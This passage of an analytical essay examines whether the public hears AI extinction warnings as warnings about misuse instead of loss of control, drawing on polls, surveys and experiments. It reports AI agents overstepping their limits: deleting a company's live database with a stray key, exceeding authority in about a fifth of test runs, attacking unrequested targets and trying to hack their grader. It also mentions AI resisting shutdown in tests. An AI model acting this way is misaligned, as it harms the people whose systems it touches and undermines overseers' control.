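In the tool view, an AI system has no goals, so the danger depends on who is using it and what they want. Asked in the survey about the top misconception, one expert wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI destroying humanity. Another thought the misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI. This expert expected it to come from slow harms that accumulate, such as fake news, growing inequality and autonomous weapons that lead to more military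 confrontation. Both experts mention rogue AI but rank another risk above it, misuse for the first and structural risk for the second, so neither has confused rogue AI with something else. The survey published only a selection of answers and doesn't show how many experts agree with these two.

It is less clear whether these experts are making an informed judgement. Of the sample, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Among those at least fairly familiar with the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15 per cent believed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. The survey attributes some of the scepticism to not knowing the research, but people who are already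 worried have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same pattern.

An experiment within the survey gives the ignorance explanation little support. Each participant read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one on AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI. None of the texts changed opinions much. But reading a short text is a weak test of how real familiarity would affect opinions, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people invited had replied, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

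Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, found the same division by a different method. They conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, and used a computer to analyze about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million tweets. One of the three main debates they identified is about what AI is, with views ranging from a passive tool to something like a coworker. In 2023 one interviewee dismissed the coworker idea as a "marketing ploy" and said AI was still a tool. Another was willing to call a chatbot an "early proto-entity".

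Whether people see AI as a tool affects whom they blame. One interviewee had sat on an AI ethics committee that broke up without agreeing on any standard. He thought the culprit was obviously "the person who gave the order", because in his view an AI only does as it is told. Another, who also saw AI as a tool, thought that an AI that couldn't refuse would let an evil and creative person cause enormous damage.

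Anthis and colleagues also noticed that the people they interviewed mostly thought of independence as a single line from tool to coworker, on which a machine can become more independent only by becoming less of a tool. This is simpler than the view of other researchers, who treat the user's independence and the machine's as separate, so that both can be high at once. Thinking of independence this way could make it hard to imagine a system that acts without instructions while its owners remain fully responsible for it. The interviews are too old to show whether people still think this way after using the AI systems of 2026, and the interviewees were not a representative sample even of AI professionals.

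### When nobody gave the order

The tool view was easier to defend when software waited for instructions. Companies now give AI agents a task and let them work out the steps and carry them out. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what one of these agents did in late April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a company's systems where programmers can try things out safely. It ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it. It found a key to the company's cloud account in an unrelated file and, without being told to, used the key to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database.

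Johnson and Verdicchio could rightly say that the agent stayed within the limits of its software and hardware, since it could issue only commands that the cloud provider's system accepted. But a Roomba's limits are reassuring because a Roomba can do so little. An agent that can write its own commands can do whatever the keys it finds allow, and its owners may not know which keys are accessible. When Johnson and Verdicchio asked who put the knife in the robot's hand, they assumed that someone had given it the knife deliberately, but at PocketOS someone had merely left a key where the agent could find it.

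One deleted database is far from a catastrophe, and a single case can't show how often agents do such things. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon tried to measure this in thousands of test runs. Agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 per cent of cases. Overstepping an instruction is much less serious than escaping control, since the user can often stop the agent and repair the damage. But the result does show that people can no longer safely assume the software they use only does as it is told.

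Defenders of the tool view reply that people chose to put the agent to work at PocketOS and left the key where it could find it. Brinsa argues that calling an agent "rogue" doesn't explain how it got the power to do harm, and warns that companies may use the word as an excuse. He reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

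The defenders are right that a company should be held responsible when its software deletes customers' data. But being responsible for a harm is different from intending it. A farmer is responsible if his bull escapes and hurts someone, even if he never meant to let it out. Nobody at PocketOS wanted to lose the database, so by the definitions used here the deletion was an accident, not misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a broader form of the defenders' reply, which they call the "Argument from Human Frailty". According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as malice, recklessness or lack of foresight. On this view, society already has good reason to reduce those failings, so there is little need to spend much on studying how a superintelligent AI might take over.

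They point out that independent research groups might each act sensibly and still create a danger together. A defender could answer that failing to coordinate is a human failing too, but if every possible harm counts as a human failing, the claim is true of all technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do about AI. Finding out which failings matter requires studying how AI systems get out of control. PocketOS could have kept its database if someone had considered what an agent might do with a stray key, which means thinking about the agent as well as the people around it.

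"I'm more afraid of people" can express two different fears. Someone who fears a dictator with an obedient AI has ranked misuse above loss of control. Someone who fears that a company in a hurry will release a system it can't stop is also afraid of people, but the event they fear is loss of control. If a pollster asks the second person to choose between "people misusing AI" and "AI acting on its own", either answer will leave out part of what they think.

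## The view that the warnings invite the weapons reading

People who hear a warning about AI and think of weapons may do so because of how the speaker worded it. On this view, speakers who fear losing control of AI often don't say who would cause the harm, or they compare AI to nuclear war, or they mention terrorists a sentence later. Listeners then think of whichever danger the speaker made easiest to picture. The published warnings show whether speakers do this, but not how listeners interpret them.

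### The statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's statement, which Rethink Priorities asked Americans about, is a single 22-word sentence. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) printed it in full. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and almost every part of that could describe either loss of control or misuse.

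"Extinction" is a result, and the sentence doesn't specify how it would happen. "From AI" doesn't settle whether a person would be responsible, since English speakers talk about deaths from lightning as well as deaths from guns, where somebody usually pulled the trigger. "Global priority" is a call for governments to act, but it doesn't specify how. They could respond by keeping AI models away from terrorists or by slowing down the companies that train the models.

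The rest of the sentence places AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Nuclear war suggests weapons used deliberately, since even a war that began with a false alarm would normally need someone to order a launch. An ordinary pandemic is more like an uncontrolled AI than an armed state because nobody plans it, although a reader who worries about engineered viruses may think of those. These are the only two examples the sentence gives a reader who wonders how AI could kill everyone, even though "alongside" strictly compares only how urgent the three risks are. The survey respondents who objected to the nuclear comparison were mostly objecting to the comparison of urgency.

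In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, explained why the statement compares the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He mentioned pandemics because few people had worried about them before COVID-19, and nuclear war because countries had managed to cooperate against it. He also listed malicious use among the immediate risks and treated the threat that "future AIs" might pose to human existence as a separate one. The sentence that more than 350 people signed does not make this distinction.

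The statement was probably vague on purpose. According to its preamble, people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a short statement would help open up discussion. If it had named a mechanism, people who agreed that AI could cause extinction but disagreed about how might not have signed.

Even so, the wording didn't lead everyone to think of weapons. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, opened his New York Times report by saying that the technology these leaders were building might one day threaten humanity. His opening is as vague about the cause as the original warning, but it doesn't mention terrorists or hostile states.

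### The warnings of September 2026

By 2026 the people giving the warnings had become much more explicit. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The only danger they spelled out was that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". One signatory was OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September he published an essay of his own, *An Alien Mind* (2026), in which, by Mowshowitz's summary (2026), he called alignment the core problem of AI research. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.)

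The warning that drew the most powerful supporters came on 12 September from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) listed the risk of losing control of AI systems, then misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, then economic disruption. But both reasons he gave for slowing down now concerned control.

One was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which could happen faster than people can understand and control the results. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked "targets they were not asked to attack", unrelated to their task, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident caused little damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could use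 a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet.

The phrase "not asked to attack" makes it clear that no person wanted the attacks, which the 2023 statement did not do for the disaster it warned of. Still, a hurried reader could miss it, because the feared disaster is a cyberattack and Amodei had classed cyberattacks as misuse a few paragraphs earlier.

The other chief executives' endorsements were less informative. They arrived within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. In his first reply, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to give independent evaluators the access an employee would have. None of the three identified a danger in these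 remarks, so someone who saw only the remarks would have had to guess what the danger was.

Altman named two dangers in a longer statement, which Kanchwala reported on 14 September in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. One was humanity losing control of the future to AI. The other was a person or company using a very powerful AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else". That would be misuse, but by somebody at the top of society rather than a terrorist with a virus.

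Several news organisations understood Amodei's essay as a warning about loss of control. Berkowitz described a "rogue-agent takeover of the entire internet", and Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* carried a similar subheading. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) summed up the concern as AI evading human control. These journalists had the essay in front of them, which most of the public did not, but their coverage is a counterexample to the idea that such warnings are always heard as warnings about weapons.

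Reporters can bring up misuse even when the speaker is talking about something else. Early in *'Dario is right'*, Brewster (2026) reminded readers that Anthropic had just revealed attempts to use its Claude chatbot to make bioweapons. A reader could easily conclude that the companies wanted to slow down because of the bioweapons. In late November, Altman called for limits on superintelligent AI so that "people remain in control of the future". In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) reported this alongside a spate of hacks in which people had used AI or were thought to have.

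If vague wording causes much of the misunderstanding, people should have misread the clearer warnings of 2026 less often than the 2023 statement. Even if they did, that wouldn't prove the wording was responsible, because the Hugging Face incident also gave people a real example to picture.

### What companies put in their safety frameworks

AI companies also describe these dangers in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

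The frameworks concentrated on categories the companies had defined in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also included loss of control, but Stelling and colleagues judged the measures against it "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically described open research directions where they should have described safeguards.

The difference is understandable, because bioweapons risk is easier to test for than loss of control. A company can test whether its model helps a person with little training make a known pathogen by comparing what people manage with and without it. If the model does help, the company knows roughly what to do, which is to make the model refuse and keep certain customers out. To test for loss of control, the company has to predict what a system will do when it gets a chance to escape supervision, and the system might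 hide its abilities during the test.

The weapons categories were not very precise either. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without tying them to anything measurable. But an official who read several frameworks would probably get a clearer idea of AI-assisted weapons than of an AI that escapes control, and might reasonably assume that the companies worried more about weapons.

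According to Kanchwala, Altman has pointed out another limitation, that the older frameworks dealt mainly with the release of finished models. That focus suits misuse by customers, who can't use a model until its release, but a company could lose control of a model while still training it. OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. The 2025 scores don't reflect that change.

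### Why speakers talk about weapons

Weapons are easier to explain than loss of control. A speaker can describe a poisoned water supply in one sentence, but describing a system that learns the wrong goal takes several minutes and sounds like the plot of a film. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei complained that some of the least sensible people dominated discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024 and used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction". Speakers who want to avoid sounding like that will be tempted to talk about anthrax, and their listeners may then take them seriously but worry about misuse instead of loss of control.

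Officials also know who should handle a weapons warning. A minister who hears about an engineered virus can call the health department, and one who hears about a hacked power station can call a cybersecurity agency. Some governments now have institutes that test AI models, but most ministers would still find it harder to say whose job it is to stop a system that its own developer can't.

The simplest reason is that many people who warn about losing control of AI also fear misuse. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the latest AI models already posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity and that biological risks might soon follow, as Free Press Journal's *Biological risks may soon follow* reported. According to *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of him, he has said he worries most about easy access to biological weapons. A reader who comes away from Amodei's work thinking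 mainly about bioweapons may therefore have understood him correctly, and would be wrong only to assume that his reasons for slowing down in September were the same.

### The language of an arms race

Comparisons with nuclear weapons can make people think of rival states as well as bombs. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute object to this in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of using "the pretense of an AI arms race" and speculation about existential risk to hurry AI into defence and critical infrastructure under weaker safety standards than older technologies had to meet. They also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that AI is a way of supporting decisions or automating tasks, not a weapon.

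Khlaaf and Myers West contrast AI companies with the nuclear engineers of the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. He held that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both, and that the companies use engineering terms such as "safety case" without their old meaning. They would presumably want to know what level of risk OpenAI's safety cases allow, and who chose it.

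Part of this criticism fits Amodei. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian countries allows, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, published in The Decoder, had already called his June essay "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Someone who finishes the September essay more worried about China than about runaway agents is responding to something Amodei wrote. The criticism fits the 2023 statement less well, since Hendrycks cited nuclear war as an example of cooperation.

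Khlaaf and Myers West would count loss of control among the speculative risks, and they are not trying to defend the warning about it. Much of their concern is that unreliable AI will make deadly mistakes in military use, and that enemies will exploit its weaknesses. Such mistakes are also accident risks, though more ordinary ones than loss of control. If they are right, talk of an arms race draws attention away from malfunctions as well as from loss of control.

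### Where misuse and loss of control overlap

A listener who thinks of weapons may be partly right, because an AI that escaped control could use the same weapons as a terrorist. The botnet in Amodei's scenario would do the same damage if a criminal gang built it. A person might also release a dangerous system on purpose and then be unable to regain control of it, like the gang that couldn't stop its ransom attack on the grid.

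Richard Ngo, a researcher then recently or still at OpenAI, used this overlap to argue against the distinction altogether.

He did so as a provocation in a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research he had done there. He argues that people will increasingly misuse AI by telling an agent to do something by itself. After that, a misused agent and a misaligned one look much the same "except for the very first bit", and he doubts that the first bit should decide how people classify threats.

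He then argues that the technical work overlaps. A company that monitors its AI for bad behaviour needs much of the same equipment to monitor its users. Looking for a model that behaves well until it switches to a different aim is like looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger somebody has planted. Researchers worry that one AI could pass another a concealed message that makes it misbehave, and a user who words a request to get round a model's safeguards does something similar.

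Ngo thinks that, for governments, it matters more which group has the AI. People usually discuss bioweapons as a terrorist threat, which is a reason to restrict access to powerful models. But he points out that states have probably built most of the worst bioweapons. States will have powerful AI whatever happens, so someone worried about states might want models to be more freely available, to help with defence. Who has the AI also matters for misalignment, since a misaligned AI on one server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a major military has deployed throughout its forces.

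Ngo therefore proposes to talk about a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately. He says that most of the time, nobody needs to know whether the people or the AIs are in charge.

If he is right, mistaking loss of control for misuse does less harm than it seems, because people who want protection from terrorists will support much of the same work. The argument is strongest for monitoring and security, and weaker where no human wanted anything bad. Checking users' requests would not have exposed the agents in the Hugging Face incident, since by Amodei's account nobody had requested the attacks. Ngo's definition also leaves out the grid system that overloads a line by mistake, because that system isn't trying to seize anything.

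The distinction between misuse and loss of control also affects what a developer has to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that misuse depends on the safeguards developers install and how they test them. Loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Landymore reported that Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security around its weights. The delay gave the company time for both tasks, which supports Ngo, although the tasks are still separate.

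In September, Amodei was asking for companies to slow down work on models that had not been released or stolen. A listener who thinks only of terrorists may not see why they should.

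## What polls show about which danger people have in mind

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, reports that 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12 per cent gave no opinion, and 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm.

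The poll sampled 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026), a Turkish news report on it. A 19-point gap is very unlikely to arise by chance in a sample of that size. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. That goes a little beyond the result. More Americans put human users first, but the question forced a choice, so it couldn't measure how much more any of them worry.

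### How far the two answers overlap

The poll's totals alone imply that between 40 and 67 per cent of adults were concerned about human survival but didn't choose autonomous agents as the greater worry. Out of every 100 adults, 73 were concerned about survival and 33 chose autonomous agents. Even if all 33 were among the 73, the other 40 were concerned about survival but didn't choose autonomous agents. The number can't be higher than 67, because only 67 adults didn't choose autonomous agents.

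Some of those people had no opinion on the second question, and counting only the ones who chose human users gives a lower range. The 73 who were concerned and the 52 who chose human users add up to 125, so at least 25 of the 100 must be in both groups, and at most 52 could be.

Between a quarter and a half of American adults, then, think future AI could threaten human survival and worry more about the people using it than about the AI itself. If listeners do mistake loss of control for misuse, many of them should be in this group. But the group could also include people who had a runaway AI in mind when they answered the survival question and feared a dictator more. They would give the same two answers as people who thought the question was about terrorists, so the figures fit both explanations.

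The two questions also differed in the amount of harm involved. One was about human survival and the other about harm to humanity, which could stop well short of extinction. A bank clerk who understood both questions might choose human users on the second because she sees AI-assisted fraud every week. That answer would be consistent with thinking that only a runaway machine could kill everyone.

It's also unclear which humans people had in mind. In the same poll, 74 per cent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 26 per cent both distrusted those leaders and were among the 52 per cent who worried more about human users. That doesn't prove they expected the leaders to do the harm, but it is a reason not to assume that the 52 per cent were thinking of terrorists.

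"Autonomous agents" is ambiguous too. If a criminal tells an agent to attack hospitals and leaves it to work out how, the criminal is using AI to do harm and the agent is acting autonomously. Someone worried about that could reasonably have given either answer.

### Asking about AI that acts on its own

A pollster can avoid the forced choice by asking about loss of control separately. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Given the phrase "on their own", respondents were probably not thinking of a terrorist directing the models.

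This makes the Quinnipiac result easier to interpret. If more than half of Americans worry about AI acting on its own, but only a third choose it as the greater worry, then at least a sixth of adults have that worry but rank another above it. This estimate is rough because the two polls used different samples and wording. Still, it suggests that many people who didn't choose autonomous agents knew about the danger and took it seriously, which favours re-ranking.

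The CBS poll doesn't rule out reinterpretation, though, because CBS asked people what they feared rather than what they thought a speaker giving a warning feared. A person who worries about AI acting on its own may still hear a chief executive talk about extinction and assume that such a sensible speaker must mean bioweapons.

In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Slightly under half gave that much importance to competing with China. If most people had taken the September warnings to be about hostile states, competition with China might have ranked higher. The evidence is weak, though, because someone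 who fears a hostile state's AI could prefer a treaty to competition.

"Human control" can also mean several things. A researcher may take it to mean that engineers can correct a system and switch it off, while others may take it to mean that a person should approve every air strike or that a human manager should decide who gets fired. People with any of these meanings in mind can agree that human control is very important.

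One respondent quoted by the Associated Press shows how these fears can coexist. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", which sounds more like a complaint about his own lack of power than a prediction about escaped machines. A pollster who asked him only about "loss of control" wouldn't know which of these concerns his answer referred to.

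The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026) asked about accidents more directly, and 69.5 per cent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will "have unintended outcomes that are harmful". This counts against the strongest version of Byrnes's idea, that newcomers can hardly take unintended harm from AI seriously.

But "unintended outcomes" covers everything from a drug with a nasty side effect to the end of civilisation, and respondents may have been thinking of less serious harms. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. In the same survey, 51.7 per cent agreed that AI will have unintended outcomes that are valuable, so at least 21 per cent must have agreed with both statements. It is reasonable to believe both, but the overlap means that the 69.5 per cent were not all pessimists. The result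 also can't show how many of them think an accident could be catastrophic.

### What a list of threats does

AI can look like a much smaller worry when people compare it with other disasters. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American adults to choose from a list up to three things most likely to cause human extinction.

| Cause | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
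| Global warming or climate change | 34% |
| A pandemic | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% |
| Robots or artificial intelligence | 16% |
| A huge eruption or tsunami | 15% |
| A religious end of the world | 12% |
| The loss of bees | 11% |
| A flare from the sun | 7% |
| Zombies | 3% |
| Invading aliens | 2% |

The 16 per cent who chose AI are far fewer than the 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll, but the two figures are compatible, because someone can be somewhat concerned that AI threatens human survival and still think nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are all more likely to end it. The polls were also thirteen months apart, and the Hugging Face incident and the September warnings came between them. The two figures alone don't show how much of the gap comes from the question format and how much from a change in opinion.

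The limit of three choices doesn't fully explain AI's low score. People who chose any causes picked about 2.3 on average, and at least about three in ten adults stopped before their third choice. Even if all of the 16 per cent who chose AI were in that group, about 15 per cent of adults could have added AI and didn't.

The list also affects which AI fears get counted. A respondent who expects terrorists to use AI to design a virus could choose either "a pandemic" or "robots or artificial intelligence", and one who expects AI to set off a nuclear war has a similar choice. A respondent who imagines the machines themselves wiping people out has only one obvious option, which mentions "robots" by name. So the 16 per cent may be closer to a count of people who fear runaway machines than of everyone who thinks AI could be involved in extinction. This is a guess, because YouGov didn't ask respondents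 what they had pictured.

Asking people to choose from a list can even change which political party looks more worried. In September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats said the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). On the 2025 extinction list, 12 per cent of Democrats chose AI, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans. That six-point gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the large Democratic lead seen in the 2026 poll.

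The other items on the list probably explain the difference between the parties. Among Democrats, 56 per cent chose climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans, and Democrats were also much more likely to choose a pandemic. A Democrat who was quite worried about AI could easily have used all three choices on other things. Opinion may also have shifted over the year, as the parties argued about regulating AI. Either way, the 2025 list does not show that Republicans had understood the warning about AI better than Democrats had.

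The age groups show the same competition between threats. AI was chosen by 21 per cent of respondents under 30 and 11 per cent of those aged 65 and over, but climate change was chosen by 49 per cent of the younger group and 26 per cent of the older. Younger people can worry more about AI than older people do and still rank it below another threat, as did many of the younger people who rejected the extinction statement in Rethink Priorities' study.

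Lists also remind people of dangers they might not have thought of. Many of Nader and colleagues' respondents picked killer robots from a list, whereas few of Carpenter and Young's brought up science fiction unprompted. The surveys asked about different subjects, so comparing them can't measure the effect of a list, but it suggests that picking an item is weak evidence that someone would have thought of it without the list. But few of YouGov's respondents chose zombies or aliens, so most people evidently don't pick a frightening item just because it's listed.

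A more careful definition of the threat helps only if it includes a cause. GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance, surveyed Americans about global risks for a 2019 report. Its *Topline questionnaire* defined a global risk for respondents as one that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10 per cent of the world's population. That definition excludes small accidents, but it leaves open whether the harm comes from a runaway machine, a hostile state or mass unemployment.

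### Questions that leave out the cause

Many poll questions about the danger of AI don't specify who or what would do the harm. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in which about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The figure was 70 per cent among Kamala Harris voters and 60 per cent among Donald Trump voters. By September 2026, only 22 per cent of Americans put the chance at very small or zero. These answers don't show which danger people had in mind, because someone who expects a dictator to destroy humanity with AI could give the same answer as someone who expects nobody to be in control of it.

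Answers about what to do also don't show which danger people have in mind. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing its development. A pause would keep companies from building a system they can't control and criminals from getting a more capable one to misuse. Quinnipiac's respondents preferred safety to staying at the forefront of innovation by 81 per cent to 14, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), but "safety" could mean safety from either danger.

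In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, half of the Americans polled thought that advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". This phrase is also broad, since a safeguard might protect against misuse, like a filter that blocks requests for help making bombs, or against loss of control, like an off switch that the AI can't disable.

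The institute also tested what people knew about AI. Just under half of adults correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. Two months earlier, 55 per cent of YouGov's respondents had said they understood the issues surrounding AI at least a fair amount. Listeners who don't know that AI systems have resisted shutdown in tests have less reason to take a warning about it literally. They might conclude that the speaker is wrong or means something else, but the survey can't show which.

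The table below compares the wording of these questions.

| Poll | What people judged | Does the wording separate loss of control from misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether human users or autonomous agents concern them more | Yes, but respondents had to choose one |
| CBS News | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Yes |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | How important it is to keep AI under human control | Partly, because "human control" has several meanings |
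| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Whether AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes | It separates accidents from misuse, but includes minor accidents |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether future AI systems could threaten human survival | No |
| Politico, in Landymore | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | No |
| YouGov, 2026 | How serious the risks of AI are | No |
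| YouGov, 2025 | The likeliest causes of human extinction | No |
| Future of Life Institute | The chance of significant harm without safeguards | No |

All of these polls are American, so their ranking may not hold elsewhere. People in a country with no large AI companies might worry less about a company losing control of its AI system and more about what a foreign government could do with such a system.

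To test whether people reinterpret a warning, a poll has to ask them to explain it in their own words, and none of the questions did. Quinnipiac could have come much closer to such a test by asking the 73 per cent who were concerned about human survival what they thought the people giving the September warnings were afraid of.

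## What experiments show about how warnings are received

Polls measure what people fear, but an experiment is needed to show how a warning affected those fears. Several teams have run experiments on messages about AI risk, or closely related studies. They measured belief, concern and willingness to act, but rarely asked people what they thought a warning meant.

### Extinction headlines and everyday worries

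Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines and the opening lines of their stories, all presenting AI as a catastrophic risk. Another group read five about AI's immediate effects on society, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines differed in subject but not in style. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing existential risks, immediate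 risks and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February 2024 and by 0.25 points in June, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those are small shifts, about 6 or 7 per cent of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10 the rise was 0.31 points, but it was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested. They had registered 69, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance.

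Reading catastrophe headlines did not clearly reduce concern about immediate harms. In May, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. In June, with 4,800 participants, those who had read them rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference chance could easily produce. Judging by the published figures, a real drop of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with the June result. If catastrophe headlines distract people at all, the effect is small, at least in the minutes after reading them. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion shouldn't treat present and future risks as alternatives.

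None of the 19 outcomes that Hoes and Gilardi list separates misuse from loss of control. They describe existential risk as AI eluding human control. Their immediate risks include both biased decisions, which can be unintentional, and deepfake pornography, which people make deliberately. A participant who thought the catastrophe headlines were about terrorists could have given the same ratings as one who took them literally.

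Hoes and Gilardi did not ask participants what they were picturing, which makes two of the results harder to interpret. In February, the catastrophe headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, though the effect was weaker in June and was not statistically significant after the correction. Alarm about one danger may have spread to others, or some readers may have thought the headlines were about familiar harms. Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is odd if they had extinction in mind, since extinction would be far worse than losing jobs. The scale stopped at 10, which may have left them no room to show the difference, or they may have been imagining something milder.

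In October 2025, Travis M.'s *Study Report* described a survey in which 403 Americans read definitions of 16 possible problems with AI and rated their concern about each. People who were more worried about any one problem tended to be more worried about every other, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. So if a warning about runaway AI makes people more worried about runaway AI, that could reflect general unease rather than understanding of the warning.

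The same study offers some support for re-ranking. The three problems that worried participants most were misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control, which are mainly things people do to one another with AI. Superintelligence and handing more and more control to AI ranked lower, although participants were on average at least somewhat concerned about both. Participants rated each problem separately and were shown its definition, so it is hard to explain the order as mistaking one danger for another.

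### Describing AI as if it were human

Critics of phrases such as "the model thinks" say this wording gives the public a false idea of what AI is. If they are right, it should make AI seem more like an independent agent and less like a tool. That might help people understand a warning about loss of control, or it might encourage them to picture Skynet.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether the phrases have any such effect. They recruited Americans with no background in computer science and gave each of them seven or eight pages of articles. Some read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix.

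Each set of articles came in a human-like version and a plain one. Where the human-like version of an article on language models had "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do", the plain version had "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them". The researchers also changed who was acting, so that a sentence in which AI crafts content, for instance, would become one in which people use AI to produce it.

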